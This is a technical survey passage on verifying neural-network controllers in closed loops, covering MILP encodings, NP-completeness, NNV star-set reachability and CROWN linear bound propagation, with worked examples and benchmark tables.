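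Marabou began as a new implementation of the Reluplex procedure with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). It has served for control over several steps through bounded model checking, which *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes as a symbolic analysis of k copies of a system. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) writes out the condition to prove. Without the limits on individual states, it is

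I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−2}, x_{k−1}) → Q(N(x₀)) ∧ … ∧ Q(N(x_{k−1}))

where I describes the initial states, T links each state to the next, N is the controller network and Q is the property that its output must have. The verifier looks for a trajectory that satisfies the left side and breaks the right. The depth k starts at 1 and increases, so a bug that appears within a few steps turns up while the query is still small.

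*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used Marabou this way in the tool whiRL 2.0, for controllers in computer and networked systems. With a dynamics network g, T(x, x′) would be x′ = g(x), and the query would be the unrolled network with its intermediate states.

### A pendulum with learned sine and cosine

In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues applied the MILP encoding to whole loops. Their method requires a linearly definable environment, meaning a plant that can be described by a finite set of linear constraints, which may include integer variables. One of their examples is a 1-kilogram cart on a frictionless track of length 10. With position z, velocity v and a force a applied for one second, the next position is z + v + a/2 and the next velocity is v + a. If the cart would leave the track, it stops at the end instead. Encoding the two ends requires binary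 variables, as encoding ReLUs does, but the plant model doesn't have to be learned.

For other plants, they train a ReLU network to imitate the environment and encode it the same way as the controller. They allow any measure of the approximation error, including an average over sample points, so a network with a small error can still be far off at a single state. Their tool, NSVerify, builds one set of constraints per time step and passes all the sets together to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver.

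The test case was a pendulum that the controller holds upright by applying a torque. The state was updated every 0.05 seconds. The team trained networks only for the sine and cosine and wrote the rest of the equations directly as linear constraints. Each step needed about 1,214 constraints, 727 continuous variables and 246 binary variables.

In one query, the solver found that a pendulum leaning left and already falling further left could accelerate to 0.2 radians per second in one step. It proved that this can't happen in the mirror-image case on the right, so the controller doesn't treat the two sides alike. The published counterexample starts at −0.049 radians, outside the published range of starting angles, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

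For longer runs, the pendulum started up to π/64 radians (0.049) to the right, with a velocity of up to 0.3 in the same direction. The team checked whether its angle could still be at or above each of four thresholds, from π/70 down to π/500, after a given number of steps. The table gives the shortest and longest solving times across the four thresholds.

| Steps | Simulated time | Binary variables | Shortest time | Longest time |
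|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 246 | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| 2 | 0.10 s | 492 | 0.16 s | 0.26 s |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 738 | 0.34 s | 1.20 s |
| 4 | 0.20 s | 984 | 1.46 s | 2.17 s |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1,230 | 3.01 s | 8.26 s |
| 6 | 0.30 s | 1,476 | 16.91 s | 20.29 s |
| 7 | 0.35 s | 1,722 | 29.11 s | 69.95 s |
| 8 | 0.40 s | 1,968 | 77.42 s | 149.81 s |

The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time grows much faster. Eight steps cover less than half a second of motion. The encoding probably adds to the solving time, because it used one large constant M everywhere and computed no bounds for individual neurons.

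When the answer was yes, the tool returned the trajectory. For two steps and a threshold of π/100, or 0.031 radians, the pendulum starts at 0.049 with velocity 0.115. A torque of −1.54 takes it to 0.045 with velocity −0.075, and a torque of −0.93 takes it to 0.037 with velocity −0.176. The controller is pushing the right way but hasn't had enough time. (The pendulum's own equations give −0.079 for the first new velocity, so the learned model is slightly off.)

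Akintunde and colleagues also compared NSVerify with other tools on 81 properties of single networks, with a two-hour limit for each property. NSVerify solved 63% of them, Reluplex 53%, and Planet, which combines SMT and MILP techniques, 64%. Neither NSVerify nor Planet was clearly better on these tests. Planet was fastest on 29 properties and NSVerify on 16, but NSVerify had the lower average time.

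### NP-completeness

The underlying decision problem is whether a given ReLU network with rational weights has a real-valued input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. This problem is NP-complete. Every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP.

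In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) prove membership in NP by using the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. It follows that reachability is also solvable in polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs they have. Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the original proof by Katz and colleagues, which uses the input itself as the certificate, even though a real number may need too many digits to write down. The 2018 proof sketch by Akintunde and colleagues has the same gap.

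The hardness proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. For an input x between 0 and 1, the expression

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½)

is the distance from x to ½, and it reaches ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Two ReLUs can therefore make a continuous input act as a true-or-false variable. For each clause, the network also computes max(0, 1 − c), where c adds up the three terms, with x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. The result is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if all three are false. The network adds up the distances and subtracts the clause results. With n variables, its output reaches n/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This network has a single hidden layer and a single output, so making networks shallow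 doesn't remove the worst case.

For a loop, the network is the unrolled one, so its size includes all T copies. Akintunde and colleagues state that reaching a set of states in one step, reaching it in a given number of steps, and producing a given action after a given number of steps are all NP-complete. Safety is the opposite question, whether no bad trajectory exists, and in the 2021 paper they show that it is coNP-complete over a bounded number of steps. A bad trajectory has a short certificate, but nobody knows of one for safety that works in every case.

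### Temporal properties of neural agents

Many requirements concern the order of events, such as "reach the goal within ten steps and avoid the holes until then". Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Later work extended the 2018 encoding to bounded temporal logic formulas, which refer only to a fixed number of steps.

The 2021 paper added plants that can respond to an action in several ways, so one starting state leads to a branching tree of trajectories. Its properties are written in a logic called CTL, which can require a condition to hold on every path or on at least one. Checking these properties is PSPACE-hard (the class PSPACE contains NP), and it is undecidable for properties without a step limit. Each extra response gives the solver another choice. A single MILP can encode all the branches, with binary variables that select among them, or each path can have its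 own MILP.

Akintunde and colleagues compared a single MILP with separate MILPs for each path, using an agent that crosses a slippery 3 × 3 grid with two holes. Each move can take the agent in the intended direction or to either side of it, and the controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Proving that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with the single MILP and 10 seconds with the separate ones. At nine steps, the single MILP exceeded the one-hour limit, while the separate ones took 33 seconds. The separate MILPs were faster because they had tighter bounds on the agent's position, which is encoded as nine numbers, with a 1 for the tile it occupies and 0 for the rest. When the next tile can be any of three, the single MILP bounds each of those three numbers between 0 and 1, which also allows the agent to be on several tiles at once or on none. Each separate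 MILP follows one path, so the next tile is known exactly.

An aircraft example gave the opposite result. A collision-avoidance system of nine small networks advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with one of three accelerations each second, giving up to 59,049 paths over ten seconds. When the aircraft was initially descending at 19.5 feet per second, the bounds stayed tight and the single MILP took 0.48 seconds to prove safety at the tenth second, while the separate MILPs took 170 seconds. With the same networks and number of steps, the single MILP took 1,302 seconds when the initial rate was 39.5 feet per second and timed out when it was 43.5. The researchers attribute the hard cases to starting states near the border between safe and unsafe, where the bounds are looser.

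Other work in the same line verifies controllers with memory. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) introduced a recursive MILP that needs fewer variables than the earlier method of unrolling a recurrent controller into a long feedforward network. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended this to several agents and to LTL, a logic of statements about a single trajectory. Its method first propagates bounds through the steps, which sometimes settles the property without an MILP. Otherwise, the MILP omits binary variables for the ReLUs that the bounds show are always on or always off.

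Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The unrolling method took more than two hours for five steps and failed at six. For ten steps, the 2023 method took between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds, and the new one took between 396 and 553. That is about a fourfold speedup, though they describe the gain as around an order of magnitude. They replaced the simulators' nonlinear equations with piecewise-linear approximations rather than learning the plant from data. The MILP would encode a ReLU dynamics network in the same way.

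### Rounding and solver tolerances

These methods are exact in real arithmetic, but most MILP solvers use floating-point numbers and accept a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by no more than a small tolerance. Gurobi's default is 10⁻⁶. In the scalar loop, the largest state after two steps is exactly 0.0625. If the unsafe states begin at 0.0625001, the loop is safe, but a solver with this tolerance may still report that it reaches an unsafe state.

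Loose bounds make this worse. If a solver treats μ = 0.000001 as zero and the upper bound u is 10,000, the constraint y ≤ uμ allows an output of 0.01 from a ReLU that should be off. In an unrolled network, an error like this at the first step passes through every later copy and may grow.

A false proof can go unnoticed because, unlike a false alarm, it has no reported trajectory to replay. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, warn that rounding can make an unsafe output look unreachable. They therefore add a small non-negative slack variable to each neuron's constraints, so that a slightly inaccurate solution still counts. The solver minimises the sum of the slacks, and they accept a solution if the sum is at most 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ for problems with binary inputs. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that rounding could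 in theory invalidate their results, but saw no such case in their experiments.

Enlarging the unsafe set slightly before the query gives further protection. If the solver still finds no bad trajectory, the original property holds with a margin. The margin needed depends on both the solver's tolerance and how much the later steps can amplify an error.

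## Propagating star sets through the loop in NNV

MILP and SMT solvers search for a single bad trajectory. NNV, an open-source MATLAB toolbox developed mainly at Vanderbilt University, instead starts from the whole set of initial states and works forwards, computing the set of values that each layer can produce. It represents most of these sets as star sets. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019) proposed the method for single networks, and *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) extended it to control loops.

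### Star sets and affine layers

A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are basis vectors, and linear constraints on a list of coefficients a:

x = c + Va, where Ha ≤ d

Each coefficient vector a that satisfies the constraints gives one point of the set. With c = 0, V the identity matrix and two coefficients between −1 and 1, the star is a square. Adding the constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 cuts off one corner. A zonotope is a star whose only constraints keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. It is always symmetric about its centre, so it can't be a square with one corner missing.

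An affine layer turns one star into another without any error:

W(c + Va) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)a

Only the centre and the basis change, and the constraints stay the same. Cutting a star along a flat boundary is just as easy, because a linear condition on x is also a linear condition on a, and adds one row to H. NNV also has an older method based on polyhedra, which repeatedly converts between descriptions by faces and by corners, and this takes a lot of computation. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *NNV* that the polyhedron method timed out on most of the ACAS Xu networks.

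### Splitting a star at an unstable ReLU

To pass a star through a ReLU, NNV first bounds the neuron's input over that star. Exact bounds take two linear programs, so NNV starts with a quick estimate from the ranges of the star's coefficients. If the input is never negative, the star stays the same, and if it is never positive, NNV sets that neuron's output to zero. If the input can take either sign, the ReLU is unstable, and the exact method splits the star where the input is zero and continues with both parts.

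The scalar loop from the earlier sections needs one such split. Its controller is −0.5·ReLU(x), and its dynamics network computes s − 0.5·ReLU(s) with s = x + u. The initial states form a star with a single coefficient, x = a, with a between −1 and 1. The controller's ReLU is unstable, and the cut at a = 0 gives two stars:

| Quantity | Star with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | Star with −1 ≤ a ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| State x | a | a |
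| Action u | −0.5a | 0 |
| Sum s | 0.5a | a |
| Next state | 0.25a | a |
| Range of next state | [0, 0.25] | [−1, 0] |

The sum s is never negative in the first star and never positive in the second, so the ReLU in the dynamics network causes no further split. Together the two stars cover exactly [−1, 0.25]. Neither star splits at later steps because each stays on one side of zero. In realistic loops, however, the number of stars can grow quickly.

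The coefficient a still refers to the initial state, so counterexamples are easy to read off. If next states of 0.2 and above are unsafe, the first star gives 0.25a ≥ 0.2, or a ≥ 0.8, so the unsafe starting states are those from 0.8 to 1. An MILP solver would normally return only one of these states.

### Keeping one star

The approximate method avoids the split by adding a coefficient for the ReLU's output. If the input z lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive, the new coefficient y has to satisfy

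y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The third constraint is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the three together form a triangle around the bend. The MILP encoding allows the same triangle when its binary variable can take any value from 0 to 1.

In the scalar loop, let a₁ be the initial state and a₂ the output of the controller's ReLU. The constraints are a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ a₁ and a₂ ≤ 0.5a₁ + 0.5. Then s = a₁ − 0.5a₂, which lies between −1 and 0.5, so the second ReLU is unstable too. It needs a coefficient a₃, with a₃ ≥ 0, a₃ ≥ s and a₃ ≤ (s + 1)/3. The next state is

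x′ = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

The star's range over all the constraints is [−1, 0.25], the same as the exact answer. But the star still allows transitions that the real loop can't make. For example, from a starting state of 0 the real loop stays at 0, while the star allows any next state between −0.375 and 0. This slack doesn't affect the range here, but in larger networks it often does.

On one ACAS Xu property, Tran and colleagues' exact method gave a definite answer for all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds and proved the property for 42 of them. The one-star method took 52 seconds, proved 29 and left 16 undecided. However, the exact method can prove fewer instances when time is limited. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran 20 instances of the same property with a limit of 15 minutes each. The one-star method proved 10 and the exact method 8, because the exact method ran out of time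 on nine. A variant that skips half of the linear programs took less than half as long as the one-star method on average, but proved only one instance.

### The link between state and action

Suppose the plant is linear, x′ = Ax + Bu. The controller's output star has the same coefficients as the state that went into it:

x = c₁ + V₁a

u = c₂ + V₂a

Ax + Bu = (Ac₁ + Bc₂) + (AV₁ + BV₂)a

Each choice of a fixes both the state and the action, so the next star contains no pairs that match a state with the controller's output for a different state. (Coefficients that the one-star method adds inside the controller have zero columns in V₁.) According to Tran and colleagues, sharing coefficients between the state and the action can eliminate the explosive loosening they saw when propagating polyhedra through loops.

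A ReLU dynamics network f needs no method beyond the one used for the controller. The state and action, stacked together, form one star that passes through the layers of f.

The link weakens or disappears if a tool converts the sets between the controller and the plant. In the scalar loop, separate boxes for x and u lose it completely, as shown earlier. A zonotope for the pair (x, u) keeps part of the link because it can tilt with the controller's response. But it has to enclose the ReLU in a parallelogram, 0.5x ≤ p ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which includes negative outputs that a ReLU cannot produce. A separate zonotope for the action, with its own coefficients, is as bad as separate boxes. The table compares the three options, with the dynamics network applied exactly to the range of s in each case.

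| Sets passed to the dynamics network | Range of s | Range of next state |
|---|---|---|
| Separate boxes for x and u | [−1.5, 1] | [−1.5, 0.5] |
| One zonotope for the pair | [−1, 0.75] | [−1, 0.375] |
| One star for the pair | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.25] |

At each time step, NNV's approximate method for closed loops replaces all the reachable star sets with their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them. This leaves only one set to carry forward, but loses some precision because the box doesn't record how the state variables depend on each other.

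### Which plants each version accepts

| Version | Plants in a closed loop | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | Linear and nonlinear differential equations, discrete and continuous time | Feedforward and convolutional networks |
| 2 (2023) | The same, plus hybrid automata, which switch between sets of equations | Neural ODEs, recurrent networks, image segmentation |
| 3 (September 2026) | No new classes | Graph networks, video and 3D data, errors in weights, fairness, probabilistic analysis |

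The exact method covers only discrete-time linear plants whose controllers use ReLU or similar piecewise-linear activations. For nonlinear plants, NNV uses CORA's zonotopes and always over-approximates.

*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes building a closed loop from a network as the controller and a file with differential equations or a hybrid automaton as the plant. No version of NNV lists a discrete-time dynamics network among its plants, so a user who has one must first merge it with the controller and load the result as an ordinary network. To cover several steps, the user can load the unrolled network, or analyse the one-step network repeatedly and pass each output star to the next run.

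Merging creates skip connections, and NNV's support for them came late. Version 1 handled sequential networks, and ResNets, a family of image networks built around skip connections, were still listed as future work for version 2. Tumlin and colleagues verified a small ResNet with version 3, on 25 test images at each of four noise levels. For older versions, the plain chain that carries the state through extra ReLUs is the safer choice. A skip connection preserves the link only if the tool adds the two branches using their common coefficients instead of treating them as independent sets.

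NNV accepts one kind of learned plant, the neural ODE. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, alternate the controller's layers with a neural ODE, once per control step, and treat the result as one long network. They use stars if the neural ODE is linear and CORA's zonotopes if it is nonlinear.

Version 3 of NNV adds two features that could matter for a merged loop. ModelStar covers bounded errors in the weights, such as those from storing them with fewer bits, but it doesn't model low-precision arithmetic. The probabilistic mode handles networks too large for the other methods by running them on samples. The set it computes may miss some outputs, so its results are statistical guarantees rather than proofs.

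### The cruise-control study and later results

Tran and colleagues' 2020 study of adaptive cruise control is still the most detailed closed-loop experiment with NNV, though its timings are out of date. A car follows another at a set speed of 30 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLUs and acts every 0.1 seconds. The plant's six state variables are the position, velocity and acceleration of each car. For 5 seconds (50 control steps), the distance between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

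The cars start 59 to 62 metres apart, with the following car at 30 to 30.5 metres per second and the braking command at −5. Tran and colleagues divided the front car's initial speed into six ranges. They tried two plants, both written as equations, a linear one in discrete time and one in continuous time with a small friction term, 0.0001·v². The times are for the approximate method on a desktop computer.

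| Front car's initial speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Time | Nonlinear plant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | Safe | 9.60 s | Unsafe | 346.62 s |
| 28–29 | Safe | 9.45 s | Unsafe | 277.50 s |
| 27–28 | Safe | 9.82 s | Unsafe | 289.70 s |
| 26–27 | Unsafe | 17.80 s | Unsafe | 315.60 s |
| 25–26 | Unsafe | 19.24 s | Unsafe | 305.56 s |
| 24–25 | Unsafe | 18.12 s | Unsafe | 372.00 s |

When the computed set overlaps the unsafe states, NNV simulates the system from 1,000 random starting states and reports "unsafe" only if one of the simulations violates the requirement. The total time for the nonlinear plant was about 23 times that for the linear one.

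Tran and colleagues call the nonlinear results surprising and attribute them to the friction term, because the controller was trained on the linear model. But at 30 metres per second, friction contributes only 0.09 to an equation in which the braking command contributes 10. Either the linear loop was safe by a very small margin or something else differed between the runs.

Later experiments used a milder version of the problem, in which the front car brakes at −2 and starts 79 to 100 metres ahead. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, had already proved it safe with an early version of NNV, in 305 seconds on average. In their 2022 work on neural ODEs, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the original equations of this competition benchmark with two neural ODEs trained on simulation data, using the same controller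 for all three plants. All three loops were safe. The analysis took 14.9 seconds with the original equations and 998.7 seconds with the nonlinear neural ODE, for which NNV had to use zonotopes. The linear neural ODE took only 0.86 seconds but produced the largest reachable set.

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) published the latest NNV time for the benchmark in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. They ran all the tools on the same hardware. NNV did not enter the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe.

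| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 26.8 s | not entered |
| CORA | 3.1 s | 3.2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.5 s | 2.9 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |

A fifth tool, immrax, took about a tenth of a second or less in both years, but it solved a different problem, in which the controller acts continuously.

NNV's bounds were also loose on other benchmarks in 2025. It needed 1,400 regions of initial states and 99 seconds to verify a single pendulum, while JuliaReach needed 12 regions and 11 seconds. NNV could not decide several other benchmarks because the sets it computed were too large. These results are weak evidence of how NNV would perform on a merged ReLU loop, because nearly all of the competition's plants are nonlinear equations, and none is a dynamics network that NNV could propagate star sets through from start to finish.

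## Linear bounds through the joined computation graph

NNV has to solve linear programs to find the range of a state variable in a star set. Bound propagation avoids them by enclosing each output of the joined network between two linear functions of the initial state. Finding the maximum or minimum of a linear function over a box takes only multiplication and addition. The best-known algorithm of this kind is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced for image classifiers in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN is the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier in Li and colleagues' control tutorial.

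### Two lines around each ReLU

The matrix multiplications and additions in a joined network are already linear, so only the activations need approximating. A linear relaxation puts one line below the activation and another above it, and both must hold for every input z between the pre-activation bounds ℓ and u. (As before, u in formulas about one neuron is the upper bound, not the action.) If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the upper line for y = ReLU(z) passes through the points (ℓ, 0) and (u, u):

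y ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The lower line passes through the origin:

y ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1

The lower line follows the flat piece of the ReLU when α = 0 and the sloping piece when α = 1. Any α in between also gives a valid lower bound. A ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no approximation, because it is linear over its whole input range.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle in NNV's one-star method. The star keeps both lower edges of that triangle, but CROWN can use only one lower line, so its result depends on the choice of α.

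Smooth activations can be bounded by lines in the same way, which matters because many controllers use tanh, which an MILP can't encode exactly. Where the inputs to tanh are all positive, the curve bends downwards, so a chord between its ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where they are all negative, the chord lies above the curve and the tangents lie below. If the inputs can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it to the right of zero, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches it to the left of zero. A binary search finds the points of contact. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, smooth activations added only about 20% to the computing time.

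### Substituting backwards through the scalar loop

In the scalar loop from the earlier sections, one step from a state x between −1 and 1 is

p = ReLU(x)

s = x − 0.5p

r = ReLU(s)

x′ = s − 0.5r

where p belongs to the controller and r to the dynamics network. Take α = 1 at both ReLUs. The input to p lies between −1 and 1, so

x ≤ p ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

The lines for r depend on the range of s, so s needs bounds first. It contains −0.5p, which is largest when p is smallest. The upper bound on s therefore uses the lower line for p, and the lower bound uses the upper line:

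s ≤ x − 0.5x = 0.5x

s ≥ x − 0.5(0.5x + 0.5) = 0.75x − 0.25

Over the starting interval, s lies between −1 and 0.5, which gives the lines for r:

s ≤ r ≤ (s + 1)/3

The main calculation starts at the output and replaces one quantity at a time until only x remains. For the upper bound,

x′ = s − 0.5r ≤ s − 0.5s = 0.5s

0.5s = 0.5x − 0.25p ≤ 0.5x − 0.25x = 0.25x

and for the lower bound,

x′ ≥ s − 0.5(s + 1)/3 = (5/6)s − 1/6

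(5/6)s − 1/6 = (5/6)x − (5/12)p − 1/6 ≥ 0.625x − 0.375

The upper bound is largest at x = 1, where it is 0.25, and the lower bound is smallest at x = −1, where it is −1. The resulting range, [−1, 0.25], is exact.

At every ReLU, an upper bound uses the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. A lower bound does the reverse. With several state variables, the last step treats each one separately. A linear function over a box is smallest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit.

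A separate backward pass gave the bounds on s. Li and colleagues recommend this for every neuron that needs pre-activation bounds, as the simplest and tightest method. In a joined network, the passes for neurons in the dynamics network run back through the controller to the initial state. They therefore account for the link between state and action, and give s a range of [−1, 0.5], which is narrower than the [−1.5, 1] found by adding the separate ranges of x and u.

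### Where paths meet

The state reaches the dynamics network directly through the skip connection and indirectly through the controller. A backward pass follows both paths and adds their coefficients at the state.

In the upper bound above, the output depends on s directly, with coefficient 1, and through r, with coefficient −0.5, for a total of 0.5. Since s = x + u, the pass carries 0.5 to both x, along the skip connection, and the action u. Inside the controller, the weight −0.5 turns this into −0.25 at p, and the lower line for p passes −0.25 on to x. The sum at x is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the slope of the final bound, so the controller's correction offsets half of the state's direct effect.

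The order of the steps matters because the sign of a coefficient is known only after all the contributions to it have been added. The algorithm in Li and colleagues' tutorial therefore counts the edges that leave each node and moves on from the node only after it has received coefficients along all of them. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients when training a network, traverses the graph the same way, and one bounding pass takes about as long as one gradient pass.

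The auto_LiRPA library (automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis) automates this for any computation graph whose operations have linear relaxations. α,β-CROWN uses the library to compute all its bounds.

### Interval and forward propagation

Interval propagation moves through the graph in the opposite direction and keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each node. On this graph it gives [−2, 1], as shown earlier, because it does not track the dependence between x and u.

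Forward linear propagation is a compromise. It also starts at the input, but it stores two linear functions of x for each node. For s these are 0.75x − 0.25 and 0.5x, as before. Putting the upper one into r ≤ (s + 1)/3 gives r ≤ x/6 + 1/3. The lower bound on x′ = s − 0.5r is then

0.75x − 0.25 − 0.5(x/6 + 1/3) = (2/3)x − 5/12

which falls to about −1.083 at x = −1. The true minimum is −1. The loss arises because s occurs twice in the formula for x′. The forward method has already replaced one occurrence with its lower line and the other with its upper line, as though s could take two values at once. The backward method adds the two coefficients of s first and then replaces s only once.

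Forward propagation bounds every neuron in a single pass, whereas the backward method needs a separate calculation for each neuron's pre-activation bounds. The forward method stores one coefficient per input for each neuron, which takes little memory for a loop with four or six state variables but much more for an image.

### Choosing the lower slopes

With α = 0 at both ReLUs, the lower line for r is 0, so the upper bound on x′ is s. The lower line for p is also 0, so the upper bound on s is x, and the final bound is 1 instead of 0.25. The table compares this with other choices. "Parallel lines" gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, as CROWN's predecessor Fast-Lin did. "Smallest area" is the rule that Zhang and colleagues proposed to minimise the area between the ReLU and its lower line. It sets α to 1 if u is at least |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise.

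| Choice of lower slopes | α in the controller | α in the dynamics network | Range of next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | [−1, 1] |
| Parallel lines | 0.5 | 0.43 | [−1, 0.589] |
| Smallest area | 1 | 0 | [−1, 0.5] |
| Optimised | 1 | 1 | [−1, 0.25] |

On image classifiers with thousands of neurons, Zhang and colleagues used the smallest-area rule to certify input changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. But the rule sets each ReLU's slope in isolation. In the scalar loop, this gives the wrong slope in the dynamics network and doubles the upper limit.

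α-CROWN, the part of the verifier that the α in its name refers to, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps instead. For the scalar loop, the upper limit as a function of the two slopes is

(1 − α₁/2)(1 − α₂/2)

where α₁ belongs to the controller and α₂ to the dynamics network. Starting from 0.5 for both, the limit is 0.5625. One gradient step of size 1 raises both slopes to 0.875 and lowers the limit to 0.316. The next step would take them past 1, so the optimiser stops them there and the limit becomes 0.25. Every intermediate value is already a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

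The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. Bounding the action alone gives u ≤ −0.5α₁x. With α₁ = 0 this upper bound is 0, which is the largest action in this loop, but with α₁ = 1 it reaches 0.5. For the next state, α₁ = 1 is the better choice, so a tool that fixed the slopes while analysing the controller by itself would pick the wrong one for the loop.

α-CROWN can also optimise the pre-activation bounds together with the final bound. In Bak, Liu and Johnson's (2021) report *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, the tool's developers point out that this can give tighter results than a typical linear programming verifier. The triangle relaxation in a linear program is at least as tight as any single choice of lower line, but only for given pre-activation bounds, and joint optimisation improves those bounds too.

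An optimiser can use gradients to adjust the network's weights as well as the slopes. Certified training adjusts the controller's weights to improve the proven bound. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### A residual dynamics model in α,β-CROWN

The tutorial's first code example computes bounds for the residual model x + 0.1·NN(x), with a single state variable that starts in [−1, 1].

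The backward pass starts with coefficient 1 at the output. It carries 1 along the skip connection to x and 0.1 into the network. Suppose, for illustration, that the network's output lies between −2x − 0.5 and −2x + 0.5. Adding the two paths puts the next state between 0.8x − 0.05 and 0.8x + 0.05. For x between −1 and 1, the next state therefore lies between −0.85 and 0.85, a smaller range than x started with.

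Interval propagation could not produce this result. It would put the network's output between −2.5 and 2.5 and the next state between −1.25 and 1.25. Adding two intervals adds their widths, so the interval for x + Δ(x) can't be narrower than the interval for x. Interval bounds for a residual model therefore never shrink from one step to the next, however strongly the real loop contracts.

The operations that α,β-CROWN supports cover most of what a step network contains:

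| Part of the loop | Supported operations |
|---|---|
| Layers | Matrix multiplication, convolution |
| Activations | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, GELU, softmax |
| Joining state and action into one input | Concatenation, slicing |
| Actuator limits | Hardtanh, which clips its input |
| Smallest safety margin so far | Minimum and maximum |
| Physics terms | Sine, cosine, products, division, powers, square roots |

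The graph must return a single tensor, so a user who needs several intermediate states has to concatenate them. The initial states must form a box. By default, the solver refines its bounds for up to 360 seconds. Limiting it to one iteration returns the plain CROWN bound. The solver can also return the two linear functions, whose coefficients show how much each initial state variable contributes to the bound.

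### Splitting the input box

When the bounds are too loose to settle a property, α,β-CROWN can cut the box of initial states in half and bound each half. Cutting the scalar loop's interval at 0 makes both ReLUs stable in each half, so the bounds are exact whatever slopes are used. A cut rarely falls on a bend, but the error in the box that contains the bend shrinks as the box gets smaller.

The verifier keeps a list of boxes it has not yet proved. It takes a batch from the list, computes bounds for the whole batch in parallel on a graphics processor, drops the boxes that satisfy the property and splits each remaining box in half. Li and colleagues report that a single processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

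The choice of which side to cut makes a large difference. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply the length of each side by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, and cut the side with the largest product. Suppose a cart's position varies over a width of 2 with coefficient 0.1, and its pole's angle varies over a width of 0.2 with coefficient 3. The products are 0.2 and 0.6, so the verifier cuts the angle, although its range is ten times narrower.

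Everett describes a different way to save work when computing a reachable set rather than answering a yes-or-no question. The tool first simulates random starting states and draws a box around the results. It then stops refining any input box whose computed output lies inside the simulated box, because further refinement can't shrink the final answer.

Input splitting settles every query except exact ties, where the worst state lies on the boundary of the unsafe set and the verifier may keep splitting the boxes around it forever. If the property holds with some margin everywhere in the initial box, the bounds eventually become accurate enough to prove it on every piece. If some state violates the property by a positive amount, nearby states do too, and a search within small enough boxes will find one of them. This argument doesn't require ReLUs, so it also covers loops with tanh.

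The number of boxes is the main limitation. Halving every side of a box over four inputs gives 16 boxes. The three-step cart and pole from earlier has 16 inputs because of its disturbances, and halving each input's range once gives 65,536 boxes.

### Splitting ReLUs

The alternative is to split an unstable ReLU into its two linear cases, as SMT solvers do. But unlike a split of the input box, the condition on a hidden neuron's input usually cuts the box at a slant, and the formula for minimising over a box can't take that into account.

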